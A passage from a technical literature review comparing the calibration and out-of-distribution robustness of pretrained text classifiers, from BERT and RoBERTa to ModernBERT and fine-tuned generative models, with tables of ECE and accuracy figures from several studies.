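Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets, more of each than Desai and Durrett, but did not measure ECE. Three datasets cover sentence similarity, reading comprehension and textual entailment, and the other four are collections of film, restaurant and product reviews. For each dataset, they trained on one part or source and tested on another, for example training on reviews of American restaurants and testing on reviews of Italian ones.

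The older models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Others combined word2vec or GloVe word vectors by averaging them or by using an LSTM or a convolutional network (ConvNet). The table shows how accuracy changed when a model moved between SST-2, which contains short snippets of professional film reviews, and IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. It also shows how well each model's confidence separated SST-2 test examples from five kinds of unrelated text.

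| Model | SST-2 to IMDb, change in accuracy (points) | IMDb to SST-2, change in accuracy (points) | Mean AUROC (%) | False alarms at 95% recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | −6.8 | −7.6 | 54.2 | 88.4 |
| LSTM, word2vec | −9.5 | −26.3 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| LSTM, GloVe | −5.3 | −11.4 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | −4.4 | −8.0 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | −3.8 | −10.9 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
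| BERT Base | −4.4 | −4.3 | 88.1 | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | −5.3 | −4.3 | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | −2.8 | −3.4 | 88.7 | 43.0 |

The pretrained transformers generally lost less accuracy on new data, but how much less depended on the dataset. BERT Base lost as much accuracy as one of the ConvNets when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. When the models were trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the LSTM with word2vec's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.7%, while BERT Base's fell from 91.8% to 87.6%. Most models lost very little accuracy when tested on restaurant reviews for another cuisine.

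The largest differences were in judging how similar two sentences are, which Hendrycks and colleagues scored by the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings. When they trained on image captions and tested on video captions, the word2vec LSTM's correlation fell from 75.7% to 38.3%, while RoBERTa's barely changed, from 94.2% to 94.3%. But the pretrained models also did worse when trained on news headlines and tested on another set of news sentences. RoBERTa's correlation fell by 15.8 points and BERT Base's by 17.1.

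A smaller loss of accuracy makes it easier to stay calibrated. If a well-calibrated model's accuracy falls by 26 points on a new source, its average confidence also has to fall by 26 points, even though it wasn't trained on data from that source. A well-calibrated model that loses 4 points would have an ECE of about 4% even if its confidence didn't change at all. Desai and Durrett's results on MNLI partly fit this explanation. ESIM lost 27 points of accuracy between SNLI and MNLI and RoBERTa lost 12, so RoBERTa's confidence had to fall by less to match its accuracy.

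The last two columns of the table show results for out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and then tested them on newsgroup posts, image captions and other texts for which "positive" and "negative" make no sense. The false alarm rate is the share of SST-2 examples that a system wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, so random guessing gives a rate of 95%.

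The older models' confidence was a poor way to tell film reviews from other text, and on newsgroup posts it was worse than chance. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17% there, so it was usually more confident about the sentiment of a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about that of a film review. BERT Base scored 83% on the same posts and RoBERTa 90%.

This advantage over the older models is much larger than the one in the 2019 image study, where most of the gain came from random noise. It is also uneven. RoBERTa was the most accurate model tested, but its false alarm rate on one set of image captions was 61%. The bag-of-words model's rate was also 61%, while a model that averaged GloVe vectors had a rate of 52% and BERT Base had a rate of 22%.

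Hendrycks and colleagues did not settle why pretraining helped. They rejected higher accuracy as a full explanation, since more accurate models don't reliably lose less accuracy on new data. They also doubted that the amount of text alone explained the benefit, because GloVe was computed from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT was pretrained on only about 3 billion. They suggested that the diversity of the text and the training method may both matter.

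The choice of word vectors mattered too. Replacing word2vec with GloVe raised the mean AUROC by 13 points for the averaging model, 11 for the LSTM and 3 for the ConvNet. The older models' results therefore depend on how their word vectors were pretrained, which is another reason not to read these as comparisons between models with and without pretraining.

### A case where BERT was worse

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, reported the opposite result in the same year. They trained BERT and a TextCNN (a small convolutional network for text) on 15 of the 20 topics in the 20 Newsgroups text collection.

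BERT was more accurate than the TextCNN (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher ECE (9.5% against 4.0%). If both models were overconfident throughout, BERT's average confidence was about 97% and the TextCNN's about 88%, a gap of about nine points compared with 3.5 points in accuracy.

Kong and colleagues also tested both classifiers on texts from the five topics they had left out of training. They found that BERT was overconfident here too, assigning high probabilities to topics that could not be right. They attribute this to fine-tuning a very large network on very few labelled examples, which it can fit almost perfectly while its confidence keeps rising. They proposed two extra training penalties to prevent this.

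The unseen-topic result looks like a contradiction of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Kong and colleagues' held-out topics came from the same collection as the training topics, and the texts that Hendrycks and colleagues used came from entirely different datasets. Kong and colleagues measured how much this matters. They scored BERT from 0 to 100 on how well it flags foreign inputs using confidence thresholds of up to 50%. It scored 21.65 when the foreign inputs were film reviews and 2.66 when they were the five held-out newsgroup topics. (The classifier that met the film reviews had trained on all 20 topics.)

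The two groups also measured success differently. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model that gives film reviews 99% confidence and foreign texts 95% can reach a perfect 100%. Kong and colleagues argued that such a model is still badly miscalibrated, so they used a different score. BERT could therefore have a high AUROC and still be far too confident about foreign texts.

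### Possible reasons for the conflict

The disagreement about ECE is mainly about in-domain data, because Kong and colleagues did not test the same task on data from a new source. Desai and Durrett found their largest gains out-of-domain, and their in-domain results were mixed. Even so, BERT's in-domain ECE was 2.5% to 2.7% in Desai and Durrett's study and 6.7% to 11.6% in Kong and colleagues' study, a big difference for the same kind of model.

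The older baselines don't explain the difference between the studies, and BERT's result is the unusual one in Kong and colleagues' study. The TextCNN's ECE of 4.0% lies within the range of DA's and ESIM's in-domain results, 1.0% to 7.0%, and is about a quarter of its error rate, similar to the ratios on QQP.

The next table lists BERT's uncorrected in-domain results from both studies in order of training-set size. The first six rows are from Kong and colleagues, who used two versions each of 20 Newsgroups, Yahoo questions sorted by topic, and scientific articles from Web of Science. The last three are from Desai and Durrett.

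| Training data | Labelled examples | Classes | Maximum epochs | BERT's error rate (%) | BERT's ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 15 topics | 7,010 | 15 | 10 | 12.6 | 9.24 | 0.73 |
| 20 Newsgroups, all topics | 9,051 | 20 | 10 | 15.5 | 11.61 | 0.75 |
| Yahoo, 8 topics | 16,000 | 8 | 5 | 26.4 | 10.11 | 0.38 |
| Web of Science, 100 fields | 16,794 | 100 | 10 | 18.1 | 6.81 | 0.38 |
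| Yahoo, all topics | 20,000 | 10 | 5 | 28.1 | 10.54 | 0.37 |
| Web of Science, all fields | 22,552 | 134 | 10 | 20.6 | 6.74 | 0.33 |
| SWAG | 73,547 | 4 | 3 | 20.6 | 2.49 | 0.12 |
| QQP | 363,871 | 2 | 3 | 9.7 | 2.71 | 0.28 |
| SNLI | 549,368 | 3 | 3 | 10.0 | 2.54 | 0.26 |

(The first row's ECE is an average of five runs, which is presumably why it differs slightly from the 9.5% in the comparison with the TextCNN.)

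The number of classes doesn't seem to be the cause. Web of Science, with up to 134 classes, gave the lowest ECEs in Kong and colleagues' study, while Yahoo, with 8 or 10, gave some of the highest.

The number of labelled examples fits the results better. BERT came closest to being fully confident in every prediction on the two smallest datasets, where its ECE was about three quarters of its error rate. With 16,000 to 23,000 examples the ratio was between 0.33 and 0.38, and in Desai and Durrett's study it was below 0.3. The trend isn't smooth, since SWAG has the lowest ratio despite being the smallest of Desai and Durrett's three datasets, but it is roughly what Kong and colleagues' explanation predicts.

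Training length could produce the same pattern. Kong and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs on most datasets, and Desai and Durrett for at most three. Guo and colleagues' account depends on whether the network already classifies its training examples correctly, which happens sooner when it sees the same 7,000 examples ten times. Ten epochs on 15 newsgroup topics still took only about 2,200 updates to BERT's weights, compared with up to about 100,000 for three epochs on the much larger SNLI training set. Kong and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00005 on the newsgroup data, two and a half times the one Desai and Durrett used for BERT.

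These two explanations are hard to separate with the published results, because the smallest datasets also had the most epochs. One could fine-tune BERT on 7,000 SNLI pairs for three epochs and for ten, and compare both with the results for the full training set. If the ECE stayed low after three epochs and rose after ten, longer training would be the more likely cause.

A large labelled training set doesn't guarantee good calibration. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 373,067 examples from MNLI. On MNLI test data its average confidence was 96.2% and its accuracy 85.9%, a gap of about ten points. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, had an in-domain ECE of 1.93 points, so its average confidence and accuracy differed by at most that much. The tasks are nearly the same and both training sets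 are large, so differences in fine-tuning probably explain much of the difference in calibration. Chen and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in a hidden word in a question about each pair of sentences instead of adding a new final layer, and they may also have trained it for longer.

### The same transformer with and without pretraining

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of pretraining. That requires training the same transformer twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Researchers rarely did this for text, partly because a large transformer needs a lot of data to learn a task without pretraining.

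Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) faced this problem in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. They studied three tasks in English, Danish and Finnish, with training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 examples. They judged these sets too small to train a transformer from scratch, so they compared fine-tuned BERT models with LSTMs trained from scratch, including versions designed to express uncertainty better.

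They concluded that BERT models were generally better calibrated, but their results varied considerably by language. They measured adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that also runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better. On English voice commands, a BERT model scored close to 0, an ordinary LSTM 0.49 and an ensemble of LSTMs, which averages the predictions of several networks, 0.09. On Danish news, the ordinary LSTM scored 0.16 and the two BERT models that had learned the task well scored 0.19 and 0.20. On Danish tweets, which none of the models had trained on, the LSTM scored 0.10 and the same two BERT models 0.21 and 0.22. Desai and Durrett, by contrast, found that pretraining helped most on new sources.

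Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether their models were less certain where they made larger errors, using a rank correlation that is 1 when uncertainty and error rank the examples in the same order. For individual words, one BERT model's correlation fell from 0.56 on Danish news to 0.25 on tweets, while the ordinary LSTM's fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. In some cases, more training data lowered BERT's correlation on text from new sources. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning makes a pretrained model forget features that would have made it uncertain about unfamiliar text. Their LSTMs also differ from BERT in architecture and size, so these results can't show whether pretraining was responsible.

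Chen and colleagues compared pretrained RoBERTa and T5, a transformer from Google that produces text, with copies of each model trained from random weights. Pretraining lowered ECE on SST-2 and on AG News, which involves sorting news articles into four topics. They found a negligible benefit on MNLI and Yahoo.

Chen and colleagues describe SST-2 and AG News as the simpler datasets, but these also have far fewer labelled examples (6,920 and 10,000) than MNLI (373,067) and Yahoo (126,000). An effect of dataset size would agree with the finding for images that pretraining matters most when labels are scarce, and with Desai and Durrett's finding that BERT and RoBERTa had no calibration advantage on SNLI, their largest training set. Because the simpler datasets are also the smaller ones, Chen and colleagues' experiment can't show whether difficulty or size matters.

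Pretraining helped with Chen and colleagues' 6,920 examples and BERT did badly with Kong and colleagues' 7,010, but the two studies used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared a large network with an equally large one that started from random weights, and Kong and colleagues compared a large network with a small one. With few labels, pretraining can make a transformer better calibrated than it would otherwise be and still leave it more overconfident than a small network.

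Chen and colleagues made this comparison only on test data from the same source as the training data. Desai and Durrett's largest gains were on data from new sources, MNLI and HellaSWAG, but none of these studies trained the same transformer from random weights for comparison on those datasets.

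## Surveys of many pretrained models: size, training text and pretraining task

Few people now train a text classifier from random weights, so the choice is usually between pretrained models. These differ in size, amount of training text and pretraining task, any of which could affect calibration. Xiao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 120 combinations of pretrained model, model size, correction method and training loss.

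### Five encoders in two sizes

Xiao and colleagues chose five encoders, which are transformers that turn a whole text into numbers for a classifier to use. Each has a base and a large version.

| Model | Pretraining task | Pretraining text (GB) | Weights, base (millions) | Weights, large (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Predict hidden words; judge whether one sentence follows another | 16 | 109 | 335 |
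| XLNet | Predict words in a shuffled order | 161 | 110 | 340 |
| ELECTRA | Spot words that another model has replaced | 161 | 110 | 335 |
| RoBERTa | Predict hidden words, with different ones hidden on each pass | 161 | 125 | 335 |
| DeBERTa | Same as RoBERTa | 85 | 140 | 350 |

They trained sentiment classifiers on 25,000 IMDb film reviews and tested them on IMDb and on Yelp restaurant reviews. For natural language inference, they trained on MNLI and used SNLI as test data from a new source, while Desai and Durrett did the reverse. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on SWAG and used HellaSWAG as the new source. They used held-out data to choose a learning rate for each model and dataset, and repeated each run with six random seeds.

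All five models had a higher ECE on the new source than on the original one, and they ranked in much the same order on each task. BERT had the highest ECE on the original source in all three tasks. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, on every task and on both sources. XLNet's ECE rose most on the new sources.

ELECTRA also made the fewest mistakes and had the lowest reversed pair proportion (RPP), though its lower RPP may partly reflect its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA did well because its pretraining uses every word of a text instead of only the hidden ones, and because its input never contains the artificial symbol that marks a hidden word. They suspect that XLNet's shuffled word order makes it vulnerable to text from new sources. They did not test either explanation.

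### More text or a better method

Xiao and colleagues suggest that more pretraining text may improve calibration, because the four models with 85 to 161 GB of it had lower in-domain ECE than BERT, which had 16 GB. But BERT was the only model with a small corpus. It is also the oldest of the five and the only one whose pretraining included judging sentence pairs, so any later improvement in design could explain why it had the highest ECE. The amount of text explains little of the difference among the other four. XLNet, ELECTRA and RoBERTa were pretrained on equally large corpora, yet ELECTRA did best and XLNet did worst on text from new sources.

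Comparing released models can't separate these causes, because developers usually change the corpus, the pretraining task and the architecture together. Pretraining one architecture several times, changing only the text or only the task, would separate them. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power for this and limit their claims to existing models. Minderer and colleagues varied the number of pretraining images for one type of image network and found no consistent effect on calibration.

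In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) varied the training task without using a general corpus. They trained transformers from scratch on nine text classification datasets. One version learned to choose a label in the usual way. Another learned to predict hidden words in the labelled texts, and at test time it filled in the label as if it were a hidden word. On film reviews with five possible ratings, the ordinary classifier was well calibrated however many examples it had, while the hidden-word version needed a lot of data to match it. The training task can therefore affect calibration even when the corpus is the same. But this is little evidence of how well hidden-word prediction prepares a model for later training as an ordinary classifier, which is how BERT uses it.

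Fine-tuning settings can affect calibration more than the choice of model. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa on SNLI. ECE was 1.8% with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and about 15% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. That result comes from a single seed, but the gap is far larger than the in-domain difference of less than one point that Desai and Durrett found between BERT and RoBERTa. LoRA doesn't always do worse. For RoBERTa-large, *HypeLoRA* (2026) reports lower ECE with LoRA on two tasks and with full fine-tuning on two others.

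### Larger models on familiar and unfamiliar data

Model size is easier to study because the base and large versions of a model usually share a pretraining task and corpus. Xiao and colleagues found that the large versions had slightly higher ECE on familiar data and lower ECE on new sources, except in commonsense reasoning, where they were much better calibrated on familiar data too. The large versions also made fewer errors on both familiar data and new sources.

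*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) had already studied size, using BERT models that differ only in the number and width of their layers. The smallest has about 4 million weights and BERT Base has 110 million. Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT Base but reuses the same weights in each, so it needs only 12 million. They fine-tuned every model for two to four epochs. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five runs. The CoLA task is to classify sentences as grammatical or not.

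| Test data | 2 layers, width 128 | 4 layers, width 256 | 4 layers, width 512 | 8 layers, width 512 | BERT Base (12 layers, width 768) | ALBERT (12 layers, width 768) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In-domain* | | | | | | |
| SNLI | 2.61 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 4.46 | 2.70 | 0.86 |
| MNLI | 3.61 | 4.75 | 4.28 | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.29 |
| CoLA | 2.25 | 4.25 | 7.42 | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.90 |
| SST-2 | 4.49 | 7.07 | 7.64 | 7.83 | 8.07 | 4.73 |
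| QQP | 3.06 | 2.79 | 3.87 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| TwitterPPDB | 6.27 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 6.66 | 5.73 | 3.17 |
| *Out-of-domain* | | | | | | |
| SNLI to MNLI | 19.64 | 15.61 | 14.55 | 15.43 | 7.25 | 8.36 |
| SNLI to MNLI, temperature scaling | 18.34 | 12.92 | 11.16 | 9.38 | 4.06 | 8.13 |
| SNLI to MNLI, label smoothing | 3.65 | 6.17 | 6.82 | 6.91 | 4.98 | 4.18 |
| QQP to TwitterPPDB | 8.89 | 10.03 | 9.01 | 8.84 | 7.59 | 8.05 |

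On familiar data, ECE did not rise steadily with model size. Averaged over the six datasets, it was 3.7% for the two-layer model, 5.4% for the wider four-layer model and 4.5% for BERT Base. ALBERT had the lowest average, 3.0%, despite having fewer weights than most of the others, so the number of weights is a poor predictor of ECE.

The two-layer model's good results come partly from how little it learned. Its accuracy on CoLA was 69.4%, but about 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so a classifier that called every sentence grammatical with 70% confidence would do as well and have a very low ECE. CoLA's test set also has only 532 sentences, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of two or three percent by chance.

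BERT Base, by contrast, was overconfident on SST-2. Its ECE of 8.07% was nearly as large as its error rate of 9.4%, so it was almost fully confident in all its predictions.

After training on SNLI, the two-layer model had 2.7 times the ECE of BERT Base on MNLI. Between the two datasets, accuracy fell by 34 points for the two-layer model and 19 for BERT Base. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell by about 17 and 15 points, respectively. BERT Base was therefore better calibrated because it kept more of its accuracy, not because it lowered its confidence more on unfamiliar text. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that ECE and error rates rose together on new sources.

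On the other transfer, from Quora questions to tweets, every model's accuracy was between 86% and 87.4%, and ECE varied much less with size.

Dan and Roth's smallest model has about as many weights as ESIM, the older network that Desai and Durrett tested, and had BERT's kind of pretraining. On MNLI, its ECE was 19.64%, compared with 12.78% for ESIM, and it was 13 points less accurate. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning settings differed and ESIM was designed for sentence pairs. Still, pretraining a small transformer was evidently not enough to beat an older network on text from a new source, so BERT's advantage over ESIM probably depends on its size as well as its pretraining.

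These results only partly contradict the older belief from Guo and colleagues that larger networks are more overconfident. Xiao and colleagues' in-domain results mostly agree with it. So do Kasa and colleagues' results for transformers trained from scratch, whose calibration stayed the same or got worse as they grew from 1 to 12 layers. But larger pretrained models do better on data from new sources, which Guo and colleagues did not test.

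Two other studies found that size also helps calibration on familiar data. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) compared versions of T5 and a related question-answering model. The largest versions, with 11 billion weights, were usually more accurate and better calibrated. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested BERT models of different depths on finding inconsistencies in scan reports. Those with at least six layers had an ECE of 2.7% to 3.3%, compared with 16.5% for the four-layer model. At least 80% of the deeper models' scores were near 0 or 1, and these predictions were usually correct, so extreme confidence alone isn't evidence of poor calibration.

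Later summaries have tended to drop the distinction between familiar and new data. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed it as an established conclusion that larger pretrained models are better calibrated, though their own results "somewhat" contradicted this. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes Xiao and colleagues as finding that larger models generally give more accurate confidence estimates, but leaves out the exception for in-domain data. That summary could mislead someone who will use a classifier only on data like its training set.

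### Why ensembles helped less than expected

Xiao and colleagues also tested four ways to correct the probabilities, and ranked them by how much they lowered ECE:

1. Temperature scaling lowered it most.
2. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time and averages ten predictions, came next.
3. An ensemble of five separately fine-tuned models lowered it less.
4. A last-layer variational method, which treats the final classifier's weights as uncertain and averages 50 samples of them, raised ECE.

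The weak result for ensembles is surprising, because earlier work had found them very effective for networks without pretraining. An ensemble averages its members' predictions, so it lowers confidence only when they differ. If three members give a label 95% and two give it 5%, the average is 59%, but if all five give it 95%, the average is still 95%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their members' predictions were too similar because all five started from the same pretrained weights. Ulmer and colleagues' LSTMs started from random weights, and on English voice commands an ensemble of them was far better calibrated than a single one. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits this explanation. If it's right, pretraining makes a standard remedy for overconfidence less useful.

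The corrections lowered ECE by more points on new sources than on familiar data, mostly because there was more error to remove. In Dan and Roth's results for BERT Base, temperature scaling cut ECE by 1.4 points on SNLI, about half of the total, and by 3.2 points on MNLI, slightly less than half. It did little for ALBERT on MNLI. On tweets, where the temperature came from Quora questions, it lowered every model's ECE, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points, at most a fifth of the total.

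Dan and Roth found that label smoothing worked better than temperature scaling on out-of-domain MNLI data for every model except BERT Base. It helped the smallest model most, reducing its ECE from 19.64% to 3.65%. On in-domain data, it was less effective than temperature scaling for every model.

Xiao and colleagues also compared five training losses, using only BERT Base. They recommend focal loss, which multiplies the usual cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. For most examples, this factor was the cube of one minus the probability given to the right answer. The loss is therefore multiplied by about 0.004 when that probability is 84% and by 0.34 when it is 30%, so training does little to push the probability from 84% to 99%. Focal loss gave competitively low ECE on all three tasks, and confidence from those models best separated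 the new source from the old one. Separation was still poor for sentiment and inference, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the models were also accurate on the new source in those tasks, so there was little reason for their confidence to fall.

### ModernBERT and other newer encoders

Classifiers built on ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT released in late 2024, still seem to be miscalibrated. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) reports results on biomedical tasks for the original base model, a version with further training on clinical text and two with further training for text search, each with two classifier designs. Their ECEs were between 8.0% and 8.9%, and temperature scaling reduced them to between 4.0% and 4.9%.

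The four models share most of their pretraining, so this is closer to a controlled comparison of extra pretraining than Xiao and colleagues could make. The extra training barely changed calibration, although the clinical version was the most accurate in one of the two designs. The ECE figures are higher than BERT's in-domain ECE in Desai and Durrett's study, but the tasks are different and probably harder, so we can't conclude from them that ModernBERT is worse calibrated than BERT.

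More labelled data doesn't reliably improve a newer encoder's calibration either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes an encoder fine-tuned on 5% to 100% of a set of examples labelled by a language model. Its ECE was highest, at 9.6%, with 10% of the examples and lowest, at 4.1%, with 20%. The model was overconfident by 4.8 points with the least data and by 6.6 points with all of it. Differences between data sizes were about as large as differences between random seeds. With 5% of the data, only 14 examples were left for fitting the temperatures. If BERT becomes overconfident because it has too few examples, as Kong and colleagues suggest, overconfidence should decline more clearly as data is added.

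In the same experiment, a simple classifier that counts short word sequences was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 12.3% at the smallest size and 15.9% at the largest. This agrees with Desai and Durrett's overall finding but not with Kong and colleagues' result, in which TextCNN, an older model, was better calibrated than BERT.

### Generative models used as classifiers

Generative language models, which write text one token at a time, can also classify. The usual method is to give the model the input and a question, read the probability it assigns to each permitted label as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to add up to one. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning for classification often makes these models overconfident in wrong answers, much like earlier encoder models.

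Small training sets seem to make overconfidence worse. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on several reasoning tasks. The model was most prone to overconfidence on the smallest dataset, the small version of WinoGrande, which asks what a missing word in a sentence refers to. With the paper's own fine-tuning method, ECE was 4.9% on this version and 3.0% on the medium version, which has about four times as many examples. *C-LoRA* (2025), a rival method on the same model, had ECEs of 6.86% and 3.71%. Both methods try to prevent overconfidence, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably give higher ECEs. Temperature scaling doesn't always help either. On one of the other datasets, it raised C-LoRA's ECE from 4.00% to 6.27%.

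Whether fine-tuning improves a generative model's calibration depends on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, with Nimble-9B, which differs only by a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights trained to make the model return probabilities over a list of options. They used the same prompts for both models and read out the probabilities in the same way. Nimble was better calibrated at sorting customer requests by purpose, on both datasets they tried. On the sentiment of financial news it was worse calibrated, with a higher ECE than Qwen, and its macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights every class equally, was 12 points lower. Few comparisons in this literature isolate the effect of extra training so well, though Nimble was not trained specifically for these datasets.

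Fine-tuned encoders have mostly been better calibrated than generative models that had no training on the task. In the radiology study, Gemma and Llama gave scores as extreme as those of the better BERT models, but their scores were often wrong. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on tasks where several labels can apply at once, such as assigning some of 8,930 medical codes to a hospital note. Most codes don't apply to most notes, so ordinary ECE for a single code mainly reflects easy predictions close to zero. Henning and colleagues therefore binned assigned and unassigned labels separately and gave both groups equal weight. Encoders fine-tuned with focal loss had the best accuracy and calibration. Showing the generative models similar labelled examples helped considerably, but they still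 did worse than the encoders.

A fine-tuned encoder could lose this advantage if the mix of classes changes after deployment, for example if complaints rise from one in ten messages to four in ten. Iqbal and colleagues simulated such changes for DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on each task, and for Jev, a commercial model that its vendor describes as calibrated and that was not trained on the tasks. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, the increase in ECE differed between the two models by at most one percentage point on every dataset. Jev's larger problem was that it was poorly calibrated before any change, with an ECE of 9.5% on financial sentiment and 27.9% on hate speech.

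Calibration varies widely among generative models used without fine-tuning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) gives an ECE of 6.6% for one version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and 76.8% for a version of SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion, both on the same 500 user requests. These ECEs use the probability of the whole generated answer instead of a fixed set of labels, so they aren't comparable with the encoders' ECEs. They are comparable with each other, though, and the gap between them is far larger than any Xiao and colleagues or Dan and Roth found between encoders.

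## Confidence tracked through pretraining and fine-tuning

The surveys of finished models measured calibration only after training. They can show that a fine-tuned classifier is overconfident, but not whether the pretrained network already was or became so during fine-tuning. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) looked at RoBERTa at both stages in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*.

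### Filling in hidden words

They first tested RoBERTa on its own pretraining task, before any fine-tuning. They hid 15% of the words in a text, as in pretraining, and then tried 30% and 50%. The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that is part of RoBERTa's pretraining text, and from the six datasets in Desai and Durrett's study, used without their labels.

For each hidden word, RoBERTa gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces. The confidence is the probability of the top entry, and the prediction is right only if the writer used exactly that word. In "She plays the ___ in an orchestra", nobody could be sure of the missing word, so a well-calibrated model might give "violin" 30%, and "violin" would be right in about 30% of similar cases.

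Predicting a class label differs from predicting a missing word. A classifier for question pairs chooses between two labels, so its confidence in the label it picks is at least 50%, and a careful reader could usually work out the answer. Several words often fit a gap in a sentence, and the probability of the top word can be close to zero. RoBERTa's pretraining text is also vastly larger than the QQP training set.

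The table gives RoBERTa's ECE on hidden words. The last column gives the ECE of the classifiers that He, Chen and Zhu later fine-tuned in the ordinary way on SNLI, QQP and SWAG.

| Text | Hidden words, 15% masked | Hidden words, 30% masked | Hidden words, 50% masked | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 | – |
| SNLI (in-domain for the classifier) | 2.99 | 3.65 | 5.80 | 2.21 |
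| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 | 4.06 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 | 2.44 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 | 10.09 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 5.67 | 5.86 | 6.88 | 1.38 |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | 3.18 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 8.80 |

He, Chen and Zhu conclude that the pretrained model is fairly well calibrated on many kinds of text and remains so when more words are masked. Masking half the words raised ECE by at most three points, although ECE roughly doubled on SNLI and MNLI. ECE was higher on Wikipedia text than on SNLI and MNLI with 15% or 30% of the words masked, but lower with 50%, so the model was not consistently better calibrated on familiar text. Tweets had the highest ECE at every masking level, which suggests that they are hard for RoBERTa even before fine-tuning.

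With 15% of words masked, ECE averages 4.3% on the three sources that later supplied training labels and 4.5% on the three that did not. For the fine-tuned classifiers, the averages are 2.0% and about 7.7%. Fine-tuning was therefore associated with better calibration on the training source and worse calibration elsewhere, but the tasks are too different to compare the numbers closely. A low ECE on hidden words also doesn't require many right answers, since a model that gave its top word 10% confidence every time and was right 10% of the time would have an ECE of zero.

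The same thing seems to happen in models that predict the next word. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tracked them through pretraining and found that ECE on plain text fell very early, then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. Minderer and colleagues found slightly higher ECE after longer pretraining, but they measured it after fine-tuning on ImageNet, so the two results don't conflict.

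### Three epochs on question pairs

He, Chen and Zhu then fine-tuned RoBERTa on QQP and recorded its average confidence during training. They chose QQP as a typical failure because the resulting classifier is well calibrated on Quora questions but badly calibrated on tweets. The effect may well be weaker on other tasks. After training on SNLI, for example, ECE on the new source was only about two points higher.

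Confidence rose during training on held-out question pairs, on pairs of tweets, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. Accuracy did not keep up, and the gap was wider on tweets than on question pairs. Confidence was highest on WikiText throughout training and was close to 100% there after three epochs.

He, Chen and Zhu say that neither early stopping nor temperature scaling can fix the model's high confidence on Wikipedia text. Early stopping fails because confidence on that text was the highest at every point in the run. Temperature scaling fails because, with only two labels, it doesn't change how examples rank by confidence, so a Wikipedia passage that ranked above a question pair would stay above it.

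How bad this is depends partly on which label the classifier gave the passages. A Wikipedia passage is not a pair of questions with the same meaning, so high confidence would be defensible for "not a paraphrase" but not for "paraphrase". He, Chen and Zhu take the stricter view that a classifier should be uncertain about any text so unlike its training data. The result on tweets doesn't depend on which view is right, because pairs of tweets do have correct labels.

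### Catastrophic forgetting as an explanation

Their explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task loses what it learned from an old one. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, but the training loss doesn't penalize moving away from them.

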